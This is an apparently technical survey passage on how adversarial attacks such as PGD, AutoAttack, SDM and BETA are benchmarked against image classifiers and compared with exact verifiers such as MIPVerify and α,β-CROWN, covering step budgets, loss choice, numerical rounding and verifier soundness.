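AutoAttack's default limit of 100 steps may be too low. Liang and colleagues ran Auto-PGD and FAB for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 on 85 ImageNet images. The best values often came after step 100, and they thought even the longer runs might have stopped too early. However, they measured the loss or the size of the change to the image, and improving either does not always turn a failed attack into a successful one.

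Some researchers run even less than AutoAttack's default. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results from only 40 steps, without FAB, on a quarter of the test images. It argues that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early, but acknowledges that the shorter run will miss some borderline images. Robust accuracy from a shortened AutoAttack is therefore not directly comparable with figures from the full version, even if both are called AutoAttack.

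### Comparing 102 implementations

Inventors of new attacks usually test them against older ones on models, budgets and settings they choose themselves, so nearly every new attack looks like the best so far. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under the same conditions. They collected 20 attacks in 102 implementations, from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, and ran them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but its breakdown adds up to 650.

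AttackBench ran every attack with its default settings, apart from changes to fit the budget, and allowed at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. It enforces this limit by wrapping the model in a program that counts the passes. Once an attack has used them up, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but gets no more information about the model. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found, even if the attack would have discarded it.

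To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues plot the model's accuracy as the budget grows. A stronger attack makes the curve drop sooner and leaves less area beneath it. They then build a reference curve from the smallest successful change that *any* of the attacks found for each image. An attack's optimality on a model is

$$\frac{\text{area of the box} - \text{area under the attack's curve}}{\text{area of the box} - \text{area under the reference curve}}$$

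The box is as tall as the model's clean accuracy and as wide as the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. If the box has an area of 2, with 0.5 of it under the reference curve and 0.8 under an attack's curve, the attack scores (2 − 0.8)/(2 − 0.5) = 1.2/1.5, or 80%. The attack's final score for a dataset is its average over all the models.

The rankings also cover the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many values the attacker changes, and the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes.

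| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet | Worst on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% | PDPGD, 39.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% | APGD in ART, 25.6% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% | BIM in ART, 22.6% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% | BB, 32.0% |

σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are gradient attacks that adjust the size of the change as they go. BIM is PGD without the random start, and BB is a minimum-norm attack that starts from an image the model already misclassifies. Under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, FGSM scored 62.9%, the best version of plain PGD 93.2% and targeted Auto-PGD 97.6%. Most of the gain over FGSM therefore comes from taking many steps at all, and the refinements add a few points more.

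Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient in some way, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. Momentum is less important, since only some of the best attacks use it.

An attack's average score over several models can hide a complete failure on one of them. On a CIFAR-10 model with a defence that masks its gradients, every version of DeepFool and two of the three versions of FAB scored under 2% for the ℓ2 norm, while the best version of Auto-PGD scored 95.8%. DeepFool and FAB fooled the model on more than 90% of images, but with changes far larger than necessary. Both rely on the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, which is probably why misleading gradients worsen their results so much.

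The implementation mattered as much as the algorithm. Auto-PGD for the ℓ1 norm scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the original implementation but about 26% in ART, because ART restarts it five times by default, which uses up the allowed passes before the attack reaches smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, the original implementation scored 36.2% for ℓ2 and 39.1% for ℓ∞, compared with 95.9% and 97% in the AdvLib library. Cinà and colleagues noted that the original uses cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses DLR loss. Some implementations of FAB and Carlini-Wagner use two backward passes where one would be enough.

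Some of these low scores are partly due to the rules. Five restarts make sense when computing time is plentiful, and most Carlini-Wagner implementations are designed to run 10,000 steps for each of several values of c, far more than the limit here.

Cinà and colleagues mention five programming errors and describe three, all of which cause crashes. The original BB program crashes unless every image in a batch starts out misclassified. DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library can look up a class that does not exist. The ℓ0 FMN attack in the Foolbox library reads outside its data during projection. A crash is easier to notice than a poor default setting, which produces a plausible number that is too high.

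Scores are measured against a reference curve that combines the best results of the tested attacks, so an attack can score near 100% without being near the true optimum. If all the attacks missed a smaller adversarial change, the reference is too weak and every score is too high. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a follow-up paper, calls an attack reliable if it comes close to the smallest possible change within the query limit, but the benchmark can only estimate that change. The leaderboard is open to new attacks, so today's scores can fall when a stronger one is added. No single attack matched the combined reference on average, which is another reason to run several.

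### Newer optimisers still find more

The SDM attack, which Liu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, changes its objective during the run. It first lowers the probability of the correct class. It then lowers the probability of the second most likely class, the third and so on, to concentrate probability on a single wrong class. Each stage starts where the previous one ended.

Across eight adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, SDM caused an average error rate only 0.25 percentage points below AutoAttack's, with 15% to 20% of the computation. On one large ImageNet model, SDM caused errors on 70.31% of images in about 3 hours, while AutoAttack caused errors on 70.52% in 112 hours. When Liu and colleagues replaced Auto-PGD with SDM in AutoAttack, the average error rate on the eight networks rose by 0.41 percentage points, so the standard AutoAttack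 had missed some adversarial examples.

Liu and colleagues write that SDM was strongest at every budget, but in their results Auto-PGD is slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ budgets of 16/255 and above. SDM also requires tuning, which Auto-PGD was meant to remove, because the user has to divide the steps among cycles and stages. Liu and colleagues found their recommended values by trial and error.

### Does a smooth attack run mean a robust model?

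PGD produces an image at each step, so an evaluator can also look at how the attack progressed. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested whether a slow, smooth rise in the loss is a sign of robustness, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. He trained one network normally and two on adversarial examples, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, and recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 images for each network.

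The normally trained network classified 91.6% of the unaltered test images correctly, but none under attack. The other two networks had similar loss curves, ending at 0.39 and 0.44. Yet under an attack with a budget of 0.2, the network trained at 0.1 was only 8.35% accurate, while the one trained at 0.2 was 68.24% accurate. Durgule concludes that a smooth training run does not show that a model is robust.

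The comparison is weaker than it looks because he recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks had similar accuracy anyway (73.0% and 75.3%). His measurements of the gradient's direction support the conclusion better. At the same budget, the first successive gradients had an average similarity of 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the other, where 1 means an identical direction. The attack paths were very different, although the networks were almost equally robust. The number of steps before the first error separated the networks more clearly, but it is close to a measure of robust accuracy itself. These results are a reason not to infer robustness from the shape of a curve, but they don't establish a general rule because they come from one small architecture on one easy dataset.

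## How close does gradient ascent come to the true worst case?

A high AttackBench score does not show how close an attack comes to the most harmful allowed change. Researchers have tried to find out by giving attacks far more computation to see whether the results keep improving, and by comparing attacks with exact calculations on networks small enough to allow them.

### Many peaks of similar height

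For each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, Mądry and colleagues started PGD at 100,000 random points in the perturbation set and ran it from each point until the loss stopped rising. They did this on networks trained normally and on networks trained against PGD.

The peaks that PGD reached were about as far apart as two random points in the set would be. The loss dipped along the straight line between peaks, so they were separate peaks. But the peaks for any one image had similar losses, with no extreme outliers.

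This led Mądry and colleagues to conjecture that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, will find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. A network that withstands PGD should therefore withstand all first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where security guarantees usually cover only attackers with limited computing power.

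The conjecture covers only the maxima that a gradient search can find, and higher ones may exist. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* acknowledges that its experiment did not rule out "some isolated maxima with much larger function value". Random restarts are a poor way to rule them out, because PGD reaches a maximum only from starting points where the gradient leads there. If those points fill a millionth of the perturbation set, 100,000 random starts have less than a 10% chance of including one. In an image with many pixels, even a wide region can fill far less than a millionth of the set. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, a box half as wide as the perturbation set in every dimension fills about one part in 10^236 of the set's volume.

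In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed that isolated maxima can exist by building networks that contain them. For each image in a set, they picked a random allowed change and a random wrong label. They then trained a network to give the altered image that label while correctly classifying whatever PGD found nearby. They limited the network's confidence in the planted mistakes, because attacks found confident ones more easily. Finally, they discarded every planted example that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 across 26 networks. Because these networks were trained to contain isolated maxima, they don't show how common such maxima are in ordinarily trained networks.

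### What more effort bought

Mądry and colleagues also attacked their adversarially trained networks with increasing effort. Their MNIST network had 98.8% clean accuracy, and the ℓ∞ budget was 0.3.

| Attack on MNIST | Gradients per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
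| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

FGSM fooled the network on 3.2% of the digits, and the longest attack fooled it on 9.5%, about three times as many. Accuracy was still falling at the end of the table, so there is no reason to think that 89.3% is the true worst-case accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Other settings lowered it little further. Replacing cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss did not strengthen the attack on either dataset, which fits the conjecture.

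On MNIST, with 40 steps, 20 restarts lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Even if all the peaks have similar losses, restarts probably help because a small difference in loss can still change the predicted label. If an image's peaks all lie close to the point where the model's prediction changes, some runs will end just short of it and others just past it.

### How a verifier finds the exact answer

More computation can show that an earlier attack fell short of the worst case, but confirming that the latest attack reached it takes an exact verifier. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) built one in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* by rewriting the attacker's problem as a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

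Most of a ReLU network fits this form easily. The limits on each pixel are linear, and so is every layer apart from its ReLU units. A ReLU unit turns its input x into y = max(x, 0), which has a bend at zero. The verifier first works out a lower limit l and an upper limit u for x over all allowed images. If u is zero or less, the unit always outputs 0. If l is zero or more, the output always equals x. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and the verifier adds a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

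$$y \ge x, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le x - l(1-a), \qquad y \le u\,a$$

Suppose x can range from −2 to 3. With a = 0, the last constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0, and y ≥ x then limits x to zero or less. With a = 1, the third constraint becomes y ≤ x, so y must equal x, and y ≥ 0 then limits x to zero or more. The two values of a therefore reproduce the two halves of the ReLU exactly.

One more constraint requires some wrong class to have a higher score than the correct one. If a solver finds values that meet all the constraints, the pixel values among them form an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, the image is safe. The same method can find the smallest successful change by treating ε as a variable and minimising it.

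With k unstable units there are 2^k combinations of switches, too many to try one by one, so the solver begins by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. In the example above, an input of 1 could then produce any output from 1 to 1.8 instead of exactly 1. This looser problem allows everything the real network can do and more, so if it contains no adversarial example, neither does the network. If it has a solution that the real network could not produce, the solver picks a switch, fixes it at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process on each branch.

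The running time therefore depends largely on how many units are unstable. Tjeng and colleagues reduced that number by tightening the limits l and u. They started with interval arithmetic, which is fast but assumes that the inputs to each unit vary independently, and solved a linear program only for units that a tighter limit might show to be stable. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU units, an average of 121 were unstable at a budget of 0.1. The verifier took 3.5 seconds per digit and settled more than 95% of the digits without branching. A network of the same design that they had trained against PGD had 546 unstable units and took 136 seconds per digit.

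### PGD against the exact answer

Tjeng and colleagues used this verifier to measure how many errors PGD had missed. The clearest comparison uses four versions of one small convolutional network, each trained on MNIST for a different ℓ∞ budget. The training minimised a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, which also makes a network easier to verify. For all four versions and every test digit, the verifier either found an adversarial example or proved that none existed within the budget.

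| Budget ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | True error | Attackable digits that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of attack-caused errors that PGD missed. At ε = 0.1, PGD's error rate is only 0.27 points below the true one, but both rates include the 1.89% of digits that the network misclassifies without any attack, which take no search to find. An attacker can cause errors on another 2.49% of the digits, and PGD found 2.22%, so it missed 0.27 out of 2.49, or about 11%. At ε = 0.4, an attacker can cause errors on 22.85% of the digits and PGD found 13.09%, so it missed about 43%.

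The four rows describe four different networks, so the larger budget may not be the only reason for the increase. PGD also missed attackable digits on a network trained by a different method. With a budget of 0.1, it missed 12% of them on a small fully connected network trained against PGD.

The largest network in the study classified CIFAR-10 images and had 107,496 ReLU units. The verifier ran out of time on 0.31% of the images, so the study could give only a range for the true error. At a budget of 8/255, PGD missed between 18% and 23% of the attackable images. However, the network was a poor classifier, misclassifying 73% of unaltered images.

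Tjeng and colleagues then grouped the attackable MNIST digits by the size of the smallest change that would fool the network. PGD nearly always succeeded when a small change was enough. Its success rate fell sharply as the smallest successful change approached ε, probably because few of the allowed images are adversarial in that case. They warned that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples just within ε, so that it would falsely appear robust when tested with PGD.

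They ran PGD from a single random start for this breakdown. Mądry and colleagues' results suggest that 20 restarts would have found some of the missing examples, so the shares in the table are better read as the failure rate of basic PGD than as a limit on gradient-based attacks.

### Small errors in distance, large errors in accuracy

A later comparison makes gradient attacks look much better. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, measured how closely seven attacks together could estimate the smallest successful ℓ∞ change. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, Brendel-Bethge (the BB attack in AttackBench) and plain random noise. They used about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nine networks for each dataset. For each image, they kept the smallest successful change any attack found and compared it with the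 exact answer from MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. They published the results as the UG100 dataset.

With settings that favoured strength over speed, the group of attacks overestimated the smallest adversarial change by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, the averages were 4.65% and 2.04%. On CIFAR-10, the overestimate was less than one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale for more than 98% of the images. The faster attacks took about 8 hours on a desktop computer, while the whole study, including the exact calculations, used about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster.

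The overestimates were also predictable. A straight line fitted to the attacks' distances accounted for about 99% of the variation in the true distances. Marro and Lombardi suggest that a defender could use such a line to correct an attack's estimate when an exact calculation would take too much computation, although the corrected estimate would not be a guarantee.

An average overestimate of 4% is compatible with an attack that misses 43% of the attackable digits, because the two figures measure different things. Suppose an attack overestimates every smallest change by exactly 4%, and the budget is 0.1. It will fail on any image whose smallest successful change is between about 0.096 and 0.1, because the change it finds is just over the limit. If the smallest changes for the attackable images are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the attack misses only about 4% of those images, but if 40%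 of them fall in that band, it misses 40%. A small error in distance can therefore cause a large error in robust accuracy when many images are close to the limit, which is where Tjeng and colleagues found most of the misses.

This shows that the findings are compatible, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Even among digits with the same smallest successful change, PGD did worse on the networks that Tjeng and colleagues had trained for larger budgets. The attacks also differed in strength, since any one of seven attacks can succeed where a single PGD run fails.

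The choice of examples in UG100 may also have made the attacks look stronger than they are. Marro and Lombardi left out the cases where the verifier had not reached the exact optimum, an average of 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. If images that are hard for a verifier are also hard for an attack, the true overestimate is larger than the reported one. Their networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 weights, and the ordinarily trained ones for CIFAR-10 classified at most 56% of unaltered images correctly.

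### How far exact answers reach in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Tjeng and colleagues' work, and the annual competition VNN-COMP tracks their progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13.

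α,β-CROWN won both times. Like the verifier described above, it splits unstable units into cases, but for most networks it avoids solving a linear program for each case. It instead passes upper and lower limits through the layers, which a graphics processor can do for many cases at once. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, was only two months in the making, and its developers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to write it.

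In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Almost a third of the problems came from one sentence-classification benchmark, whose networks have about 4,000 weights and 30 inputs. A language model turns each sentence into those inputs, and the proof does not cover that model. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 and 3.8 million weights, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 problems within the 100-second limit for each. The team behind α,β-CROWN had proposed this benchmark, after removing the images that a simpler method, CROWN, could already prove safe.

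Problems on networks with more weights are not necessarily harder. α,β-CROWN also solved all 18 problems on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but some of those problems let the attacker change only one pixel.

Kaulen tested robust accuracy more directly on six networks he had trained to be easy to certify. He gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, about 5%. For one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255, it proved that 35.49% of the images were safe and left 1.34% undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%. For a wider network at 2/255, it left 14.33% undecided, so the true figure is between 60.28% and 74.61%.

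### A plain PGD attack in the verification competition

The 2026 competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that runs PGD and then tries a quick proof. Its results show how many counterexamples a plain gradient attack finds compared with full verifiers. A counterexample is any allowed input that breaks the property under test, which for the image classifiers means an adversarial example.

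| Benchmark | Found by SuperSimple | Most found by any tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 662 | 662 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 35 | 39 |
| Networks trained for certification | 11 | 11 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 38 | 47 |
| SoundnessBench | 0 | 45 |

PGD matched the best verifier on three of these benchmarks and came close on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. But verifiers often run a gradient attack before they attempt a proof, which weakens the evidence that PGD comes close to the true worst case. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN also left 40 images undecided, and some of those may have adversarial examples that no tool found.

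The sentence and aircraft benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison because the best tools solved every problem in them. PGD found all 662 counterexamples for sentences but missed 9 of the 47 for aircraft, although the aircraft networks have only five inputs and 300 units. PGD found no counterexamples on SoundnessBench, where Zhou and colleagues' method had hidden them from PGD, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed SoundnessBench, but Vibecheck's result shows that another verifier can also find most of the hidden examples.

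A very long PGD attack did better on a benchmark of two small vision transformers, networks that process an image as a series of patches. The benchmark leaves out every image that PGD could break in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, along with the images that were easy to prove safe. In 2026, none of the tools found an adversarial example among the remaining 200 images, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them safe. But the budget was only 1/255, and the networks had fewer than 80,000 weights.

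### When the verifier is wrong

Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 of those images were safe. The competition accepted this because nobody had produced a counterexample, but the lack of a counterexample does not prove that the images are safe. According to Zhou and colleagues, a verifier called Marabou also reported proofs for the whole benchmark in 2023, but those proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Zhou and colleagues created SoundnessBench to catch such mistakes, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

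A claim of safety is harder to check than an adversarial example because it depends on the verifier's code being correct. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT gave 94. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real networks use rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

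### What remains unknown for large models

Exact robust accuracy is still unknown for the models where it would matter most. The CIFAR-10 network whose true robust accuracy at 8/255 is known to within 1.34 points has a clean accuracy of only 57.19%. The top model on Croce and colleagues' leaderboard has a clean accuracy 35 points higher, but the only figure for its robust accuracy is an upper bound of 66.56%, and nobody knows how much lower the true value is.

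The small networks are a poor basis for estimating how often attacks miss adversarial examples on the leading models. PGD missed between none and all of the known counterexamples, depending on the network and its training. Researchers have also tested the leading models with stronger attacks than a single PGD run, which should have reduced the number of misses. But when several gradient attacks give similar results on a large model, they may all be missing the same adversarial examples.

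## Why does gradient ascent miss adversarial examples that exist?

Extra steps and restarts recover some of the adversarial examples that PGD misses, but not all. PGD can miss an example because it uses only the gradient at its current position, because it maximises a substitute for the error, or because the computer rounds numbers. Each problem has remedies, but none works on every network, and results in complexity theory are a reason to doubt that any fast method will.

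### Climbing the wrong side

Suppose an attacker may choose one number δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is

$$L(\delta) = \max(0.5\,\delta,\; -2\delta - 1)$$

The graph is a lopsided V with its lowest point at δ = −0.4. To the right, the loss rises gently to 0.5 at δ = 1. To the left, it rises four times as steeply and reaches 1 at δ = −1, the attacker's best response. Gradient ascent from the original input, δ = 0, moves right and ends at a loss of 0.5. More steps don't help, because the slope is 0.5 all the way, so the gradient always points away from the steeper side.

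A random start succeeds if it falls to the left of −0.4. That interval has length 0.6 in a range of length 2, so the chance of success is 0.3. The probability that ten random starts all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, which most evaluators would accept.

Suppose the attacker now chooses 20 such numbers, and the total loss is the sum of their 20 separate losses. This loss has 2²⁰ peaks, just over a million, and the highest has a loss of 20. A run reaches it only if all 20 starting values are below −0.4. The probability of that is 0.3²⁰, about 3.5 in 100 billion, so an attacker would need about 20 billion restarts for an even chance of reaching the highest peak.

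The attacker may not need the highest possible loss. An average run gets 6 of the 20 numbers right and ends with a loss of 13. If the model makes a mistake once the loss reaches 13, a single run succeeds about 58% of the time. If the mistake requires a loss of 18, a run has to get at least 16 numbers right, and the chance drops to about 5 in a million.

Nearly 80% of runs end with a loss between 12 and 14. The maximum is 20, but someone who saw this cluster after a hundred restarts might conclude that the maximum was not much higher than 14. Mądry and colleagues found a similar cluster on real images. The example shows that agreement between restarts is weak evidence against much higher peaks, though it does not show that their networks had such peaks.

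An attacker who knew that the 20 numbers had separate effects could test both ends of each range, which takes 40 evaluations. This shortcut does not work on images, because their pixels interact inside a network. Trial and error can still help, because it can make jumps that following the local slope would not. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein ran the four parts of AutoAttack on nine MNIST networks. Square, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy the most on eight of them and tied for the most on the ninth. On CIFAR-10, it was usually the weakest of the four.

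### A digit that PGD could not break

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a digit classifier trained to be easy to verify. PGD attacked an MNIST "eight" with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, taking 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, and the network still classified the image as an eight. An exact solver, using Tjeng and colleagues' method, then found a change within that budget that made the network classify it as a two.

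To see why PGD had failed, Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss on a flat slice through the perturbation set that contained the original image, PGD's best attempt and the solver's answer. The adversarial examples occupied only a corner of the slice. An attack whose steps are too long can bounce between the edges of the set without landing in such a corner, and shorter steps late in the run would help. But across much of the slice, the gradient pointed towards PGD's best attempt rather than the solver's answer, and no step size can correct that. The slice has two dimensions and the image has 784, so the plot suggests an explanation but does not prove it.

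Choosing a target class can help when changing the step size does not. A targeted attack, which pushes the image toward a chosen wrong class such as "two", follows a different gradient from an untargeted attack, which only pushes it away from the correct class, "eight". Croce and Hein compared the two using the DLR loss on networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Targeting nine wrong classes in turn gave a lower measured accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, once 35.93% instead of 48.41%, even though the untargeted attack had five restarts. On MNIST, the targeted attack usually did slightly worse. Trying every wrong class also takes more computation as the number of classes grows.

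### The highest loss may not be an error

Even a perfect search fails if it maximises the wrong quantity. Robey and colleagues give an example with ten classes, but the same problem can occur with three. If the first class is correct, cross-entropy is higher for probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 than for 0.45, 0.55 and 0, although only the second set gives the wrong class.

With K classes, only a cross-entropy above ln K guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 1/K and some other class must have a higher one. A cross-entropy below ln 2 guarantees a correct answer. Between these two values, the answer can be right or wrong. This range is empty for two classes, but it runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and from 0.69 to 6.91 for 1,000.

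Robey and colleagues argue that the loss in the usual min-max formula suits the defender but not the attacker. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, so a defender who makes cross-entropy small also makes errors rare. An attacker who raises cross-entropy is not guaranteed to cause an error, because the upper bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

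They therefore give the two sides different objectives:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \max_{j\neq y}\big(Z_j(x+\delta) - Z_y(x+\delta)\big)$$

The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but the attacker maximises the margin, which is a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. If the largest possible margin is negative, no adversarial example exists. Robey and colleagues call this a non-zero-sum game because the attacker's objective is no longer the reverse of the defender's, although the attacker still wants the model to make the mistakes the defender is trying to prevent.

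A linear classifier is enough to show the difference. Robey and colleagues give one with two inputs and three classes, whose scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The original point, (0, −1), belongs to the first class, and the attacker may move it by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.8.

| Point | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Highest cross-entropy | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
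| Highest margin | 0.43 | −0.57 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy uses the whole budget to lower the correct score, which still stays just above the other two. An attacker who maximizes the margin moves diagonally instead, which lowers the correct score less but raises the score of class 3 above it, so the model makes a mistake.

Their attack, BETA, runs a separate gradient search on the margin for each wrong class and keeps the best result. They tried it with 30 steps on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench. On every model, accuracy under BETA was within 0.17 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, and BETA ran about five times as fast. But targeted Auto-PGD, also with 30 steps, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. Targeted Auto-PGD's loss also compares the correct class's score with that of one chosen wrong class, so the results are better evidence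 for using a margin than for BETA itself.

The evidence from training is mixed. When Robey and colleagues trained a network against 10-step PGD, its accuracy under Auto-PGD peaked at 44.36% and fell to 42.62% by the end of training. When they trained a network against 10-step BETA, the margin attack, its accuracy peaked at 44.32% and ended at 44.12%. BETA nearly eliminated the late decline but did not raise the peak, and it made training slower because each image needs nine searches.

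Their guarantee also assumes that the attacker finds the largest margin, but a network's margin, like its cross-entropy, can have many local maxima. In practice the margin is sometimes harder to maximize, even though it is the correct objective. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss. The Carlini-Wagner loss, which is a margin, was weaker than cross-entropy on all five of their MNIST networks and on 3 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks, though never by more than a point.

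### When confidence rounds the gradient to zero

Cross-entropy has another weakness, which appears when a model is very confident. Its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,(\nabla Z_i - \nabla Z_y)$$

where pᵢ is the probability of wrong class i. Each term pushes the score of one wrong class up relative to the correct score, with a weight equal to that class's probability. In a confident model all these weights are tiny. That alone does not slow PGD down, because PGD uses only the sign of each entry. But if the computer rounds an entry to zero, its sign is zero too, and the pixel does not move.

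For example, multiplying logits of 5, 3 and 1 by 100 gives the nearest wrong class a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero and the attack cannot start. Even when the correct class's logit leads by only about 17, its probability rounds to exactly 1, and the usual formula loses the part of the gradient that would lower that logit.

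Gradient ascent can miss adversarial examples when almost every entry of the gradient is zero. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was still 79.67% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, which made it look almost fully robust, but fell to 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing the logits by a large constant, which doesn't change the model's predictions, made ordinary PGD effective again.

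Attacks that use differences between logits avoid the exponentials that cause the rounding. Extreme enough scaling of the logits could still make the plain margin fail, but not the DLR loss. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that scaling doesn't change FAB's result either.

Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits at every step so that the leading class is ahead by a chosen amount t. With only two classes, the gradient is then proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at 0.28 when t is about 1.28. It falls to 0.005 when t is 0.01 and to about 0.00000004 when t is 20. The best t depends on the logits, so their attack recalculates it as the image changes.

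On the same defence that Croce and Hein examined, attacking with ordinary cross-entropy left 79.12% accuracy, and attacking with the rescaled version left 40.12%. Across 15 CIFAR-10 networks, 100 steps with rescaling came within 0.36 percentage points of AutoAttack on 14. The exception was a network trained with MMA, where rescaling left 47.05% accuracy and AutoAttack left 39.76%. Ordinary cross-entropy left 47.69% on that network, so rounding explains little of the gap. The choice of target class may explain more, since on another MMA network Croce and Hein measured 50.26% accuracy with the untargeted DLR loss and 41.74% with the targeted one.

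Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy in general to rounding. But rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class has in the gradient, which could explain some of the typical one-to-three-point gain on networks whose logits are not extreme.

Croce and Hein's results on 43 networks suggest that, on average, the loss matters more than the step size. Switching from the best version of ordinary PGD to Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points on cross-entropy and 1.9 points on DLR, while switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by 5.5 points. A few defences with almost useless cross-entropy gradients contributed much of the 5.5-point drop, so on a typical network the loss matters less than the average implies.

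### Why no fast attack can always succeed

A problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding an adversarial example is in NP, since an altered image can be checked by running it through the network. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for any NP-complete problem.

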